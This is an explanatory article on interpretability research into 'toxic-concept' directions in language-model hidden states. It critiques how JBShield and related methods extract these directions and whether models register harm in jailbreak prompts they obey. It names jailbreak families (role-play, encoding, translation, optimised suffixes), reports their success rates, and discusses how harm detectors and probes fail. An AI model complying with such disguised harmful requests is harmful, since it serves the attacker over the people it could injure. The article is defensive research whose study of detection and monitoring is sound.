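# Toxic-concept subspaces in language models: extracting them from hidden states, and whether models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts they obey

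## Hidden states, harmful prompts and two senses of recognition

A toxic-concept subspace is a direction, or a small set of directions, in a large language model's internal activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. "Toxic" here means harmful in intent, so a polite request can be toxic. To find such a direction, researchers run a model on both kinds of request, record the activations, which are numbers the model computes as it produces its replies, and extract the main difference between the two sets. This work is part of interpretability, the area of AI research that studies what happens inside a model as well as what it outputs.

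Much of the interest in these directions comes from a puzzle about jailbreaks. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the models mostly do so when the requests are plain. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal rates between 96 and 100 per cent in three widely used open models. But models often answer the same kind of request when a jailbreak prompt rewords it or surrounds it with text that gets them to comply. Jailbreak methods include role-play, persuasion, translation into a rare language, encoding, and suffixes optimised by computer search. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine jailbreak methods on five open models, in which an average of 61 per cent of attempts succeeded without a defence.

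A model may obey a jailbreak prompt because the disguise keeps it from detecting the harm, so it treats the request as an ordinary one. Or it may detect the harm as it would without the disguise, but something else in the prompt prevents a refusal. Zhang and colleagues' first research question was whether a safety-trained model can recognise the toxic meaning of a jailbreak prompt at all.

A model that obeys a jailbreak prompt may have missed the harm, or it may have registered the harm and complied anyway. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that these two failures call for different interventions and that nobody can tell them apart from the model's output. If the model misses the harm, developers have to teach it to recognise disguised harmful requests. If it registers the harm, they need to tie that information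 more firmly to refusal or have a monitor read it directly. The explanation may also differ between jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) reports that a role-play jailbreak weakened the model's refusal signal and left its harmfulness signal intact, while a code-based jailbreak suppressed both.

### What a hidden state is

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of the size that most of these studies use. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's list on its own. Both parts add their result to the list they received, so that for any one token

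new list = old list + attention output + MLP output.

A hidden state, also called an activation, is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token after one layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes it as the sum of the token's initial list and everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Information that an early layer adds can therefore stay in the sum long after the model has stopped using it.

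A hidden state is a vector, typically with a thousand or more entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. One can then measure how far apart two prompts lie, or find the direction along which one group of prompts differs from another. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining one or more such directions. In most work on harmful prompts, the "subspace" is a single direction.

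A researcher who wants a hidden state that covers the whole request has to take it from the end, because in these models each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. But a chat prompt has two ends, because the chat system wraps the user's message in a template, a fixed set of formatting tokens that show where the user's turn starts and stops. The end of the instruction is the last token the user wrote, and the end of the template is the last formatting token before the reply.

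Both positions have access to every word of the request, and one might expect the choice to be a technicality. Zhao and colleagues found otherwise. They gave the three models harmful requests with and without the template tokens that follow the instruction:

| Model | Refusal rate with closing template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
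| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

So part of the refusal seems to depend on tokens with no content. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal mainly at the end of the template. Most earlier studies had read only the end of the template. If the argument is right, researchers who look only there may be measuring refusal and mistaking it for recognition of harm.

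Language models learn to refuse through safety training. After its first round of training, a model merely continues text. Developers then train it further on feedback, from human raters or another AI system, that favours helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. This training scores the model's replies and does not prescribe any particular hidden state, so whether the model forms something like a judgement of harm before refusing is an open empirical question.

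### Concepts as directions

The search for a harm direction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things people mean by this. The first is that the differences between pairs of examples that vary only in the concept all lie along one line. The second is that a linear classifier can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the hidden state can change the concept without changing other concepts.

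The first reading explains why researchers subtract one hidden state from another. For example, a sentence that begins "He is the monarch of England" has the same topic, grammar, length and language as the same sentence with "She". Subtracting one sentence's hidden state from the other's cancels what they share and ideally leaves the direction for gender.

Harm is harder to isolate. Ideally, each pair would contain a harmful and a harmless version of the same request, otherwise identical, but large collections of such pairs are difficult to build. Zhang and colleagues instead paired harmful and benign prompts at random, hoping that differences in topic and phrasing would average out across pairs while the difference in harm remained. However, any other consistent difference between the two groups will also survive the subtraction. Llorente-Saguer points out that the harmful prompts in one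 popular collection all end in a full stop and the harmless ones in another usually don't, so a classifier could separate the two nearly perfectly on punctuation alone. He stripped the punctuation before extracting anything.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the strong version of the hypothesis, on which models represent all their concepts as directions, has counterexamples. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Because the weak version claims only that some concepts are directions, it is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues add that the theorems of Park and colleagues hold only for a model's last layer, whereas researchers who study harmful prompts often read earlier ones. The hypothesis makes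 it sensible to look for a harm direction, but showing that a given model has one takes separate evidence.

### Decodable and causally used

"The model recognises the harm" can mean two different things, and much of the disagreement over jailbreaks is about which one a given experiment supports.

In the weak sense, recognition means that harm is decodable, so an outside classifier, called a probe, can tell from the hidden states whether a prompt is harmful. Researchers train the probe on hidden states with known labels and test it on new ones. In the strong sense, recognition means that the model causally uses this information, so changing it in the hidden states changes the model's judgement or behaviour.

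Weak recognition can occur without strong recognition, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the models and trained a probe, on sentences of both tenses, to read the tense of a sentence's main verb from the models' internal vectors. The probe was right 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes on models trained with an equal amount of mixed-tense text did hardly better, at 80 to 83 per cent.

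The models had largely retained tense information that was already in the ready-made word vectors they started with. When models started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped to between 60 and 63 per cent. Probing for harm raises the same worry. Requests about weapons use different words from requests about recipes, and keeping track of topic helps a language model predict the next word. A probe could therefore separate the two groups even in a model that makes no judgement of harm.

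A probe can also miss information that a model holds. Lee and colleagues recount work on a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to read whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes were trained to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had tracked the board, but not in the terms the first probes looked for. A probe's failure to find harm in a jailbreak prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has missed it.

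Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to show that information is present and to suggest hypotheses, and warn against using it alone to claim that a model relies on the information. Showing reliance requires intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for saying that a hidden state represents a property. First, the hidden state must correlate with the property, which is roughly the weak sense of recognition. Second, the model must use that information, so that it performs worse when a researcher removes it. Third, a researcher must be able to insert the information when the input lacks the property and so make the model treat the input as if it had the property. For harm, the third condition would mean altering the hidden states on a harmless request until the model treats it as dangerous.

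Even interventions can miss a direction that the model uses. If a researcher removes the direction and nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution.

In a successful jailbreak, any harm signal has by definition failed to produce a refusal, but it could still be causally used in two ways. It might control something other than refusal, such as the model's answer when asked whether the request could cause harm. Or it might produce refusals on plain requests but be outweighed by a stronger influence in the jailbreak prompt. In either case, it would be meaningful to say that the model registers the harm and complies anyway. Being able to decode the signal is not enough, because the model might encode harm without using it, just as a model might encode tense without ever needing it.

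### Prompt collections and measures

Most experiments in this field draw on the same few public collections of prompts. The sizes are those that Llorente-Saguer gives:

- AdvBench: 520 direct harmful instructions, and the usual source of plain harmful prompts.
- HarmBench: 200 standard harmful behaviours.
- JailbreakBench: 100 harmful goals.
- Alpaca: general-purpose instructions of the sort people give an assistant every day, and the usual benign baseline.
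- XSTest: 250 harmless prompts that look harmful on the surface, which makes it useful for catching a method that reacts to alarming words.

In these experiments, the first three collections supply the harmful requests in plain form. Researchers either make jailbreak prompts by applying a jailbreak method to such requests or collect jailbreak prompts that users have shared online.

Most studies compare two vectors using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch and skew a model's final representation space, with a matching change to its output step, without changing any prediction. This changes the angles, so training alone does not determine what an angle means. Lee and colleagues also note that in a space with so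 many dimensions, even random directions are nearly at right angles, so two directions picked at random should have a cosine near zero.

Researchers commonly summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold, and then the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate matters more. This is the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches when it may wrongly flag, say, 1 per cent of harmless ones. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer tested a deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters that had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught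 only 30 per cent of the harmful prompts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

Attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that get the model to comply, so it depends on how compliance is counted. Zhao and colleagues measure the related refusal rate in a common way, by searching each reply for stock refusal phrases. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it counts a rambling, useless reply as a non-refusal if the reply contains none of those phrases.

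## How a toxic-concept vector is computed

Zhang and colleagues compute their vectors with a short algorithm, and most other methods change only one or two of its steps. The algorithm takes a set of harmful prompts and an equal number of benign ones, runs a model on all of them, and returns one vector with as many entries as a hidden state.

### The JBShield algorithm

Zhang and colleagues took 850 benign prompts from Alpaca and 850 harmful ones from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. To extract a vector for their detector, they drew N = 30 prompts of each kind at random and paired each harmful prompt with a random benign one. For example, a request for malware might be paired with a request for a pancake recipe.

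They then run the model on each prompt and keep only the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer to represent the whole prompt. For each pair, they subtract the benign prompt's hidden state from the harmful prompt's, and the resulting difference vectors form the rows of a matrix D. Four of the five models they tested have hidden states with 4,096 entries, so for those models, 30 pairs give a D with 30 rows and 4,096 columns.

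The last step reduces those rows to one direction using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for breaking a matrix into simple patterns ordered by size. Each pattern consists of a direction in the space of hidden states, called a right singular vector, and a number for each row that gives how far the row extends along that direction. Zhang and colleagues keep only the largest pattern (a rank-1 SVD), and its right singular vector, v, is the toxic-concept vector.

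Zhang and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token because the model predicts the next token from it, but neither their paper nor the guide to their published code specifies whether this is the last token of the instruction or of the chat template. The end of the template seems more likely, because they set the models' system prompts with FastChat, a program that also puts user messages into chat templates.

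If so, the vector may mix harm with refusal, a worry Zhao and colleagues raise about this position. The model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers the benign ones, so the two groups differ in refusal almost as consistently as in harm, and subtraction can't separate harm from refusal.

### Choosing the layer

A model with 32 layers offers 32 places to run this procedure. To choose one, Zhang and colleagues compute a score for each layer:

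S = the average, over all pairs, of the cosine similarity between the harmful and the benign hidden state.

They use the layer with the lowest score, reasoning that the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt most sharply where their hidden states are least alike. They repeat the calculation with jailbreak and harmful prompts to get the jailbreak-concept vector, so the two vectors can come from different layers.

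The rule takes little compute, but it doesn't quite measure how well a layer separates harmful prompts from benign ones. A low score can mean that the groups are far apart, or only that all the prompts are widely scattered. Suppose that at layer A, half of each group points along one axis and the other half along a second axis at right angles to it. The average cosine over all possible pairs is 0.5, although the two groups are identical. At layer B, every benign prompt points in one direction and every harmful prompt in another, 30 degrees away. The groups are perfectly distinguishable there, but the rule picks layer A because the average cosine at layer B is higher, at 0.87.

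Real layers are unlikely to be this extreme, but a better rule would compare the gap between the groups with the scatter inside them. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses such a rule in one version of its jailbreak detector, FrameShield. This version gives each prompt an anomaly score at every layer and uses the layer with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. The calculation uses 125 benign and 125 harmful prompts and covers only the second half of the model's layers, on the grounds that the early ones reflect surface features of the text and not its meaning.

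Zhang and colleagues also report results from late layers, ranging from layer 22 of 32 in Llama 2 7B to the last layer in Llama 3 8B. Late layers raise the same worry as the end of the template, because a hidden state closer to the model's output may reflect more of what the model is about to write.

### Three pairings of prompts

Zhang and colleagues run the same algorithm on three combinations of prompts:

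- Harmful minus benign gives the toxic-concept vector for plain harmful prompts.
- Jailbreak minus benign gives a toxic-concept vector for each jailbreak method.
- Jailbreak minus harmful gives a jailbreak-concept vector for each method.

If the toxic-concept vector from jailbreak prompts resembles the one from plain harmful prompts, researchers take this as a sign that the model recognises the harm in both. The jailbreak-concept vector is meant to capture whatever the jailbreak adds that changes the model's behaviour.

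But the three vectors aren't independent. At any one layer, the average hidden states of the three groups satisfy

(jailbreak − benign) = (jailbreak − harmful) + (harmful − benign).

If each vector stays close to the difference between its two averages, the toxic-concept vector from jailbreak prompts reflects both the harm in the prompts and the way they are disguised. Whichever changes the hidden states more has the larger effect on the vector. With encoded prompts, for example, the vector might mainly separate encoded text from plain English, and some of the words that Zhang and colleagues obtained from these vectors fit that explanation.

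The pairings also differ in how much refusal confounds them. When a jailbreak works, the model complies with both the jailbreak prompt and the benign one, so refusal should largely drop out of their difference. This makes jailbreak minus benign more informative for testing whether a model recognises harm in prompts it obeys. In jailbreak minus harmful, the model tends to answer the first set of requests and refuse the second, so the resulting vector could be little more than the refusal direction with its sign reversed.

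Many of the jailbreak prompts didn't work. For most methods, Zhang and colleagues made one jailbreak prompt from each of their 850 harmful prompts, and the collection includes the failures. In their test against Vicuna 13B, none of the 50 prompts translated into Zulu succeeded, and only 10 per cent of encoded prompts did. A harm signal in the failed prompts is evidence about jailbreaks that the model resisted or failed to understand. Studying harm that a model recognises and then ignores would require keeping only the prompts it obeyed.

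### Why the result is usually close to the mean difference

In most cases, the SVD-based algorithm should give nearly the same direction as the simpler method of subtracting the average benign hidden state from the average harmful one. A short derivation shows when the two directions differ substantially.

Let μ be the average of the rows of D. This is the mean difference between harmful and benign prompts. Each row equals μ plus a deviation of its own, and the deviations add up to zero. Multiplying D by its transpose Dᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) and dividing by the number of pairs gives

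(1/N) DᵀD = μμᵀ + Σ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how widely they spread around μ in every direction. The cross terms vanish because the deviations cancel.

The right singular vectors of D are the eigenvectors of DᵀD, a standard result that *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019), a tutorial, sets out. It follows that v is the direction u, of length 1, with the largest value of

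(u · μ)² + the variance of the differences along u.

So a direction can score highest either because the differences point the same way along it, which makes the first term large, or because they vary widely along it, which makes the second term large. We want the first kind of direction. If the differences spread equally in all directions, the second term is the same for every direction and v points along μ. If they spread unequally, v tilts towards the direction of widest spread, and it stays near μ only if μ is large enough to outweigh that spread.

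For example, the difference vectors (3, 1), (4, 0) and (5, −1) have mean (4, 0). The squared length of the mean is 16, while the largest variance in any direction is only about 1.3. SVD therefore gives almost the same direction as the mean. Its top singular vector is roughly (0.999, −0.042), a little over 2 degrees away.

If the pair differences are (1, 6), (1, −6) and (1, 0), their mean is (1, 0). This is the consistent difference between the groups, because every pair differs by exactly 1 in the first entry. But the variance along the second entry is 24, compared with a squared mean of 1 along the first, so the top singular vector is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean. The procedure therefore returns a nuisance axis along which the two groups don't differ on average.

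Random pairing can cause this failure by itself. Suppose the second entry stands for topic. The three harmful prompts have hidden states (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0), and the three benign ones have (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0). If we pair prompts on the same topic, all three differences are (1, 0) and SVD gives the right answer. If we swap the benign partners of the first two harmful prompts, we get the differences from the failed example. The mean difference is still (1, 0), because pairing affects only Σ. With random pairs, the spread among harmful prompts and the spread among benign prompts add up in Σ.

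For this reason, matched pairs would help SVD even though they wouldn't change the mean difference. Zhang and colleagues could have used matched pairs in one of their three comparisons, because they made most of their jailbreak prompts from harmful prompts in the same collection. Pairing each of these jailbreak prompts with its source prompt would cancel the topic in each row.

*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls the near-equality of the top singular vector and the mean direction a folk theorem that people invoke whenever the mean is large. The paper proves a narrower result, that the two coincide exactly if the direction of greatest spread around the mean is parallel to the mean. They are not guaranteed to coincide for harmful prompts, but one can check by also computing the mean difference and measuring its angle to the top singular vector.

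Language models do contain nuisance axes. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examined difference vectors between pairs of words at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and found that the main direction among them mostly corresponded to the difference in length between the words' last tokens. Prompts vary in many such ways, and jailbreak prompts perhaps vary more than most, since some are a single line and others run to pages.

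Neither SVD nor the mean difference removes an irrelevant feature that differs consistently between the groups, such as the full stops that Llorente-Saguer had to strip out, because that feature is part of μ. SVD can also pick up a feature that varies a lot without differing between the groups.

### Small samples

Both methods also need enough prompts, because small random deviations add up across thousands of dimensions. Suppose that the typical squared distance of a difference vector from μ is ten times the squared length of μ, with the deviations spread over many directions. An average over 30 random pairs would then typically point about 30 degrees away from μ. With 850 pairs, the angle would be about 6 degrees.

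Zhang and colleagues varied N from 10 to 50 on Mistral 7B and measured the resulting detector's accuracy. On jailbreak prompts that another language model had refined automatically, accuracy rose from 0.55 at N = 10 to 0.84 at N = 30. On prompts that users had shared online, it fell from 0.90 at N = 10 to 0.81 at N = 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, but overfitting normally shrinks as data grow. The prompts used to compute the vector also determine the detector's layers and thresholds, and those choices may have caused the fall. Or perhaps no single direction fits prompts as varied as handwritten ones. They caution in the guide to their code that results vary with the random choice of prompts.

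### Centring and sign

Many researchers extract concept vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which is closely related to SVD. Standard PCA subtracts the mean from the data before finding the direction of greatest spread. Here that would be a mistake, because the mean of the difference vectors is what we want to find. In the first worked example, subtracting the mean leaves the rows (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), and PCA returns a direction 45 degrees away from the mean difference.

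Researchers get around this in two nearly equivalent ways. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference vector by +1 or −1 at random. This brings the mean close to zero, so centring has little effect, and DᵀD stays the same because it doesn't depend on the signs of the rows. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, offers a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. Each pair then contributes half its difference vector and the negative of that half, so the mean is zero and the top direction is the same as from SVD without centring.

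The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, so the software may return either v or −v. Until the sign is fixed, a high score could mean either harmful or harmless. *EasySteer* fixes it by projecting both groups onto v and reversing v if the positive group has the lower average. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode has no such step. This doesn't affect their interventions, which multiply v by the difference between the harmful and benign groups' average projections. Reversing v also reverses the sign of that difference, so the product stays the same. Anyone using cosine similarities or reading words off the vector still has to check the sign.

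For a single new prompt, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average benign hidden state from the prompt's hidden state and run SVD on the result. This matrix has only one row, so the only pattern SVD can find is the row itself. SVD just scales this difference vector to length 1 and may reverse its direction. The detector then takes the cosine between the resulting vector and the stored toxic-concept vector and compares it with a threshold.

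The subtraction improves detection, however. Zhang and colleagues' method had an average F1 score of 0.94, but the score was 0.62 when they instead compared raw hidden states with the average benign and harmful ones. The F1 score combines the share of jailbreak prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Other ways to extract a vector

The simplest alternative is to stop at the mean difference. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image models, describes it as a foundational baseline and includes a variant that uses medians, which a few extreme prompts can't distort. The mean difference doesn't require pairs or equal numbers of prompts, and its sign is always clear. It also gives the right answer in the second worked example. SVD would be justified only if it worked better in practice, and the evidence suggests that it works worse. Barez and colleagues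 cite a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods at both steering models and detecting concepts, and they add that it generally does worse than simple methods that use labels. They argue that the direction with the most variance may not be the one that carries the information of interest.

Training a probe instead finds the direction that best separates the two groups, which avoids directions in which they overlap. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1), but within each group the variance is 1 along the first entry and 25 along the second. The second entry is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt is harmful. The best linear classifier for normally distributed groups like these divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.04), almost exactly along the first axis.

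The probe's direction is better for telling prompts apart, but it may be worse for steering. Adding the mean difference to a typical benign hidden state produces a typical harmful one. Adding the probe's direction changes the first entry but barely changes the second, which could put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. The two vectors here are about 43 degrees apart, so two researchers could extract quite different harm directions from the same data without either making a mistake.

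Probes also overfit easily when data are scarce. With 60 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigns the labels at random. High accuracy on its training prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe detects toxicity, and researchers can test it only on new prompts.

"Concept activation vector" is an older name for much the same thing. One version in *SwordBench* uses a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary. Xu, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (2024). Zhang and colleagues cite this paper among several earlier reports that harmful and benign prompts have different hidden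 states.

SVD and the mean difference work only with yes-or-no labels, as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* points out. This limitation matters for harm in particular because harm comes in degrees. A question about how a poison works is more worrying than a pancake recipe and less worrying than a request for help with a murder, but the researcher has to label it either harmful or harmless. A probe that predicts a number instead of a category could use graded labels.

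A researcher can also pool the hidden states, which means averaging them over all tokens in the prompt instead of using only the last token's. The average doesn't depend on the choice between the end of the instruction and the end of the template, and it gives less weight to the positions where the model prepares its reply. But the hidden states of early tokens can't reflect anything that comes after them, and a short request has little effect on the average when the text disguising it is long. If 400 tokens of role-play surround a 20-token request, the request's tokens make up less than 5 per cent of the average. Pooling could therefore make a model appear not to recognise harm that the last token's hidden state still encodes.

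### Subspaces with many dimensions

When a concept varies in several ways, one direction may not capture it, so a researcher can keep the top k singular vectors and work with the subspace they span. For example, requests about weapons and requests about fraud may share a general direction of harm but also differ from benign prompts in their own ways. Keeping more vectors can also reduce the risk of missing a relevant direction. In the second worked example, the top singular vector missed the mean difference, but a two-dimensional subspace would contain it.

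But it would also contain the nuisance axis. The singular vectors must be at right angles to each other, and Barez and colleagues note that features inside a model often correlate or overlap, so we can't assume that the second singular vector represents a second kind of harm.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, use a subspace of 1,024 dimensions to make language models produce less toxic text. They start with 2,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, all likely to elicit toxic continuations, and let a model continue each one for up to 20 tokens. A classifier scores each continuation for toxicity. They then remove or mask one token at a time, score the text again, and label the token toxic if the score drops by at least 0.5.

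For each toxic token, the method computes a gradient at the model's final layer, which gives the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would most increase the token's probability. It scales the gradients to length 1, stacks them in a matrix, and takes the top 1,024 right singular vectors, which span the toxic subspace. While the model generates text, the method removes part of each hidden state's component in this subspace.

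On Mistral 7B, average toxicity fell from 50 to 31 per cent, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.7 to 9.2. On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, toxicity fell only from 54.3 to 53.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but there may be a simpler explanation. GPT-2 Medium's hidden states have only 1,024 entries, so a subspace of 1,024 dimensions is the entire space. Removing part of the component in that subspace would shrink every hidden state without changing its direction.

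Even in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, 1,024 dimensions are a quarter of the space, so a random subspace of that size would contain on average a quarter of any vector's squared length. The larger the subspace, the more important it is to compare it with a random one of the same size before concluding that it captures a concept.

A language model stores an output vector for each token in its vocabulary and scores the token by multiplying that vector with the hidden state. At the final layer, the gradient for a toxic token is that token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. So the subspace depends heavily on the output vectors of offensive words.

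It is therefore a subspace for toxic language, which is different from a harmful request. One of the prompts that Singh and colleagues use is the unfinished sentence "So, I'm starting to think she's full", which asks for nothing dangerous but which Mistral 7B completed with a swear word. A polite request for instructions to make a nerve agent, and a helpful answer to it, might contain no offensive words, so a classifier for toxic language could flag neither.

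## Evidence from reading the vectors as words

A toxic-concept vector is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell what it represents by looking at it. Zhang and colleagues therefore translated their vectors into words, and they rely mainly on those words to judge whether models recognise the harm in jailbreak prompts.

### From a vector to a list of words

A model normally multiplies its final hidden state by each token's output vector to score how likely that token is to come next. Zhang and colleagues put the toxic-concept vector v in place of the hidden state:

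scores = Wᵀv,

where W is the output embedding matrix, whose columns are the tokens' output vectors. They then list the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose hidden states had only three entries and v was (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the output vectors were (3, 1, 0) for "warning", (1, 3, 0) for "sorry" and (−2, 1, 4) for "pancake", the scores would be 3.0, 2.6 and −1.0, so the list would begin with "warning" and "sorry". If SVD had returned v with its sign reversed, "pancake" would come first.

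Adding v to a hidden state h changes the scores from Wᵀh to Wᵀh + Wᵀv. The list therefore shows which tokens v would make more likely if it reached the output step unchanged. Models rescale the final hidden state before this multiplication, as the formula in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) shows. Zhang and colleagues' formula omits this rescaling, which can change the order of the tokens.

Researchers call the same multiplication the logit lens when they apply it to ordinary hidden states. A probe tests only for what it was trained to detect, but with the logit lens researchers don't have to choose the candidate words in advance, so the resulting list could reveal that a supposed harm vector mostly represents politeness or punctuation.

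### Why middle layers are harder to read

Zhang and colleagues report words from the last layer for Llama 3 8B. For the other four models, they report words from layers between 65 and 75 per cent of the way through, so 8 to 14 later layers can still transform the vector.

The multiplication assumes that the vector is already in the format the output step expects, as Barez and colleagues point out. Middle layers may use another format. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the logit lens's failure at middle layers as well documented and recounts one explanation, that these layers hold information in a rotated coordinate system. In the example above, a middle layer might hold the vector (0, 1, 0), which later layers turn into (1, 0, 0). The top word would then be "sorry" at the middle layer and "warning" at the output step.

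*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports two kinds of error in the logit lens. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. Such a bias may explain why "CHANT" is among the top four words for four of Mistral 7B's nine jailbreak-concept vectors, although those four jailbreaks have little in common. To reduce these errors, the paper proposes the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer to convert hidden states to the final layer's format before reading them. Zhang and colleagues did not apply such a correction to their vectors.

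Concluding anything from a missing word is also risky. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information a model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that control refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. These vectors act largely through the part of the attention mechanism that determines what content passes from one token to another. Cheng and colleagues found interpretable concepts in the vectors' effect on that part, even when the vectors themselves had none.

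### The words from five models

On plain harmful prompts, the method gives sensible words. Mistral 7B's are "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". Llama 2 7B's list starts with "Sorry" and "cannot", and Llama 3 8B's includes "Illegal" and "legality".

The results for jailbreak prompts are more mixed. The table gives the words that Zhang and colleagues report for Mistral 7B. The last column counts how many toxic-concept lists across all five models include at least one word of warning, apology, refusal or illegality.

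| Jailbreak type | Toxic-concept words (Mistral 7B) | Jailbreak-concept words (Mistral 7B) | Models with a warning or refusal word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan | 5 of 5 |
| Automated rephrasing | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethica | yes, sure, Sure, Subject | 5 of 5 |
| Translation | translate, sorry, transl, Translation | CHANT, translate, IMIT, translated | 4 of 5 |
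| Role-play | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | character, protagon, persona, imagined | 3 of 5 |
| Decomposition | caution, sorry, unfortunately, Sorry | sure, Sure, response, Response | 3 of 5 |
| Template with optimised suffix | sure, Sure, sorry, assured | sure, Sure, mystery, CHANT | 1 of 5 |
| Encoding | decode, base, received, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received, reception | 1 of 5 |
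| Prompts shared by users | understood, received, Received, hell | understood, Hello, received, interpreted | 1 of 5 |
| Indirect hints | bekan, implement, pdata, erste | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat | 1 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that jailbreak prompts yield words similar to those from harmful prompts, and that the models therefore recognise the harm in both. But such words appear in the lists for only 24 of the 45 combinations of model and jailbreak type. Mistral 7B, the model whose words appear in the paper's main text, has them for 7 of the 9 jailbreak types, the most of any model. Llama 2 7B has them for 6, Vicuna 13B and Llama 3 8B for 4 each, and Vicuna 7B for 3. Most of the lists for user-shared, encoded and indirect prompts instead contain words such as "understood", "decode" and "step", or meaningless fragments.

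Zhang and colleagues also filtered these lists, removing unreadable characters before reporting the words. Their published code downloads a list of English words, perhaps for this purpose, although fragments such as "bekan" and "mlung" survived. Filtering makes the tables easier to read, but they no longer show how high the remaining words ranked. "Caution" might have the highest score of all, or it might come after a hundred unreadable tokens, in which case the vector would mostly represent something that doesn't translate into words.

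Many of the jailbreak prompts failed, but differences in how often the models refused don't seem to explain where "sorry" appears. Without a defence, jailbreaks succeeded in an average of 59 per cent of attempts in the 24 combinations with a warning or refusal word, and 62 per cent in the other 21. These rates are only a rough check because they come from small test sets, not the full collection. Some individual cases also don't fit that explanation. For example, role-play prompts got Mistral 7B to comply in every test, yet the corresponding list still includes "caution" and "disclaimer".

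### Harm and the text around it

Even "caution" doesn't prove that the model noticed the harmful request, because these vectors also reflect the text that the jailbreak adds, and some of the words clearly come from that text. For prompts translated into Zulu, Vicuna 13B's toxic-concept words are "South", "Johannes", "Ubuntu" and "sorry". The first three relate to South Africa, where most Zulu speakers live, not to harm.

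The word lists for the toxic-concept vector and the jailbreak-concept vector share at least one word in 22 of the 45 combinations, ignoring capital letters. For role-play on Mistral 7B, for example, both include "character" and "persona". The lists should have little in common if the first vector represented harm and the second represented the disguise.

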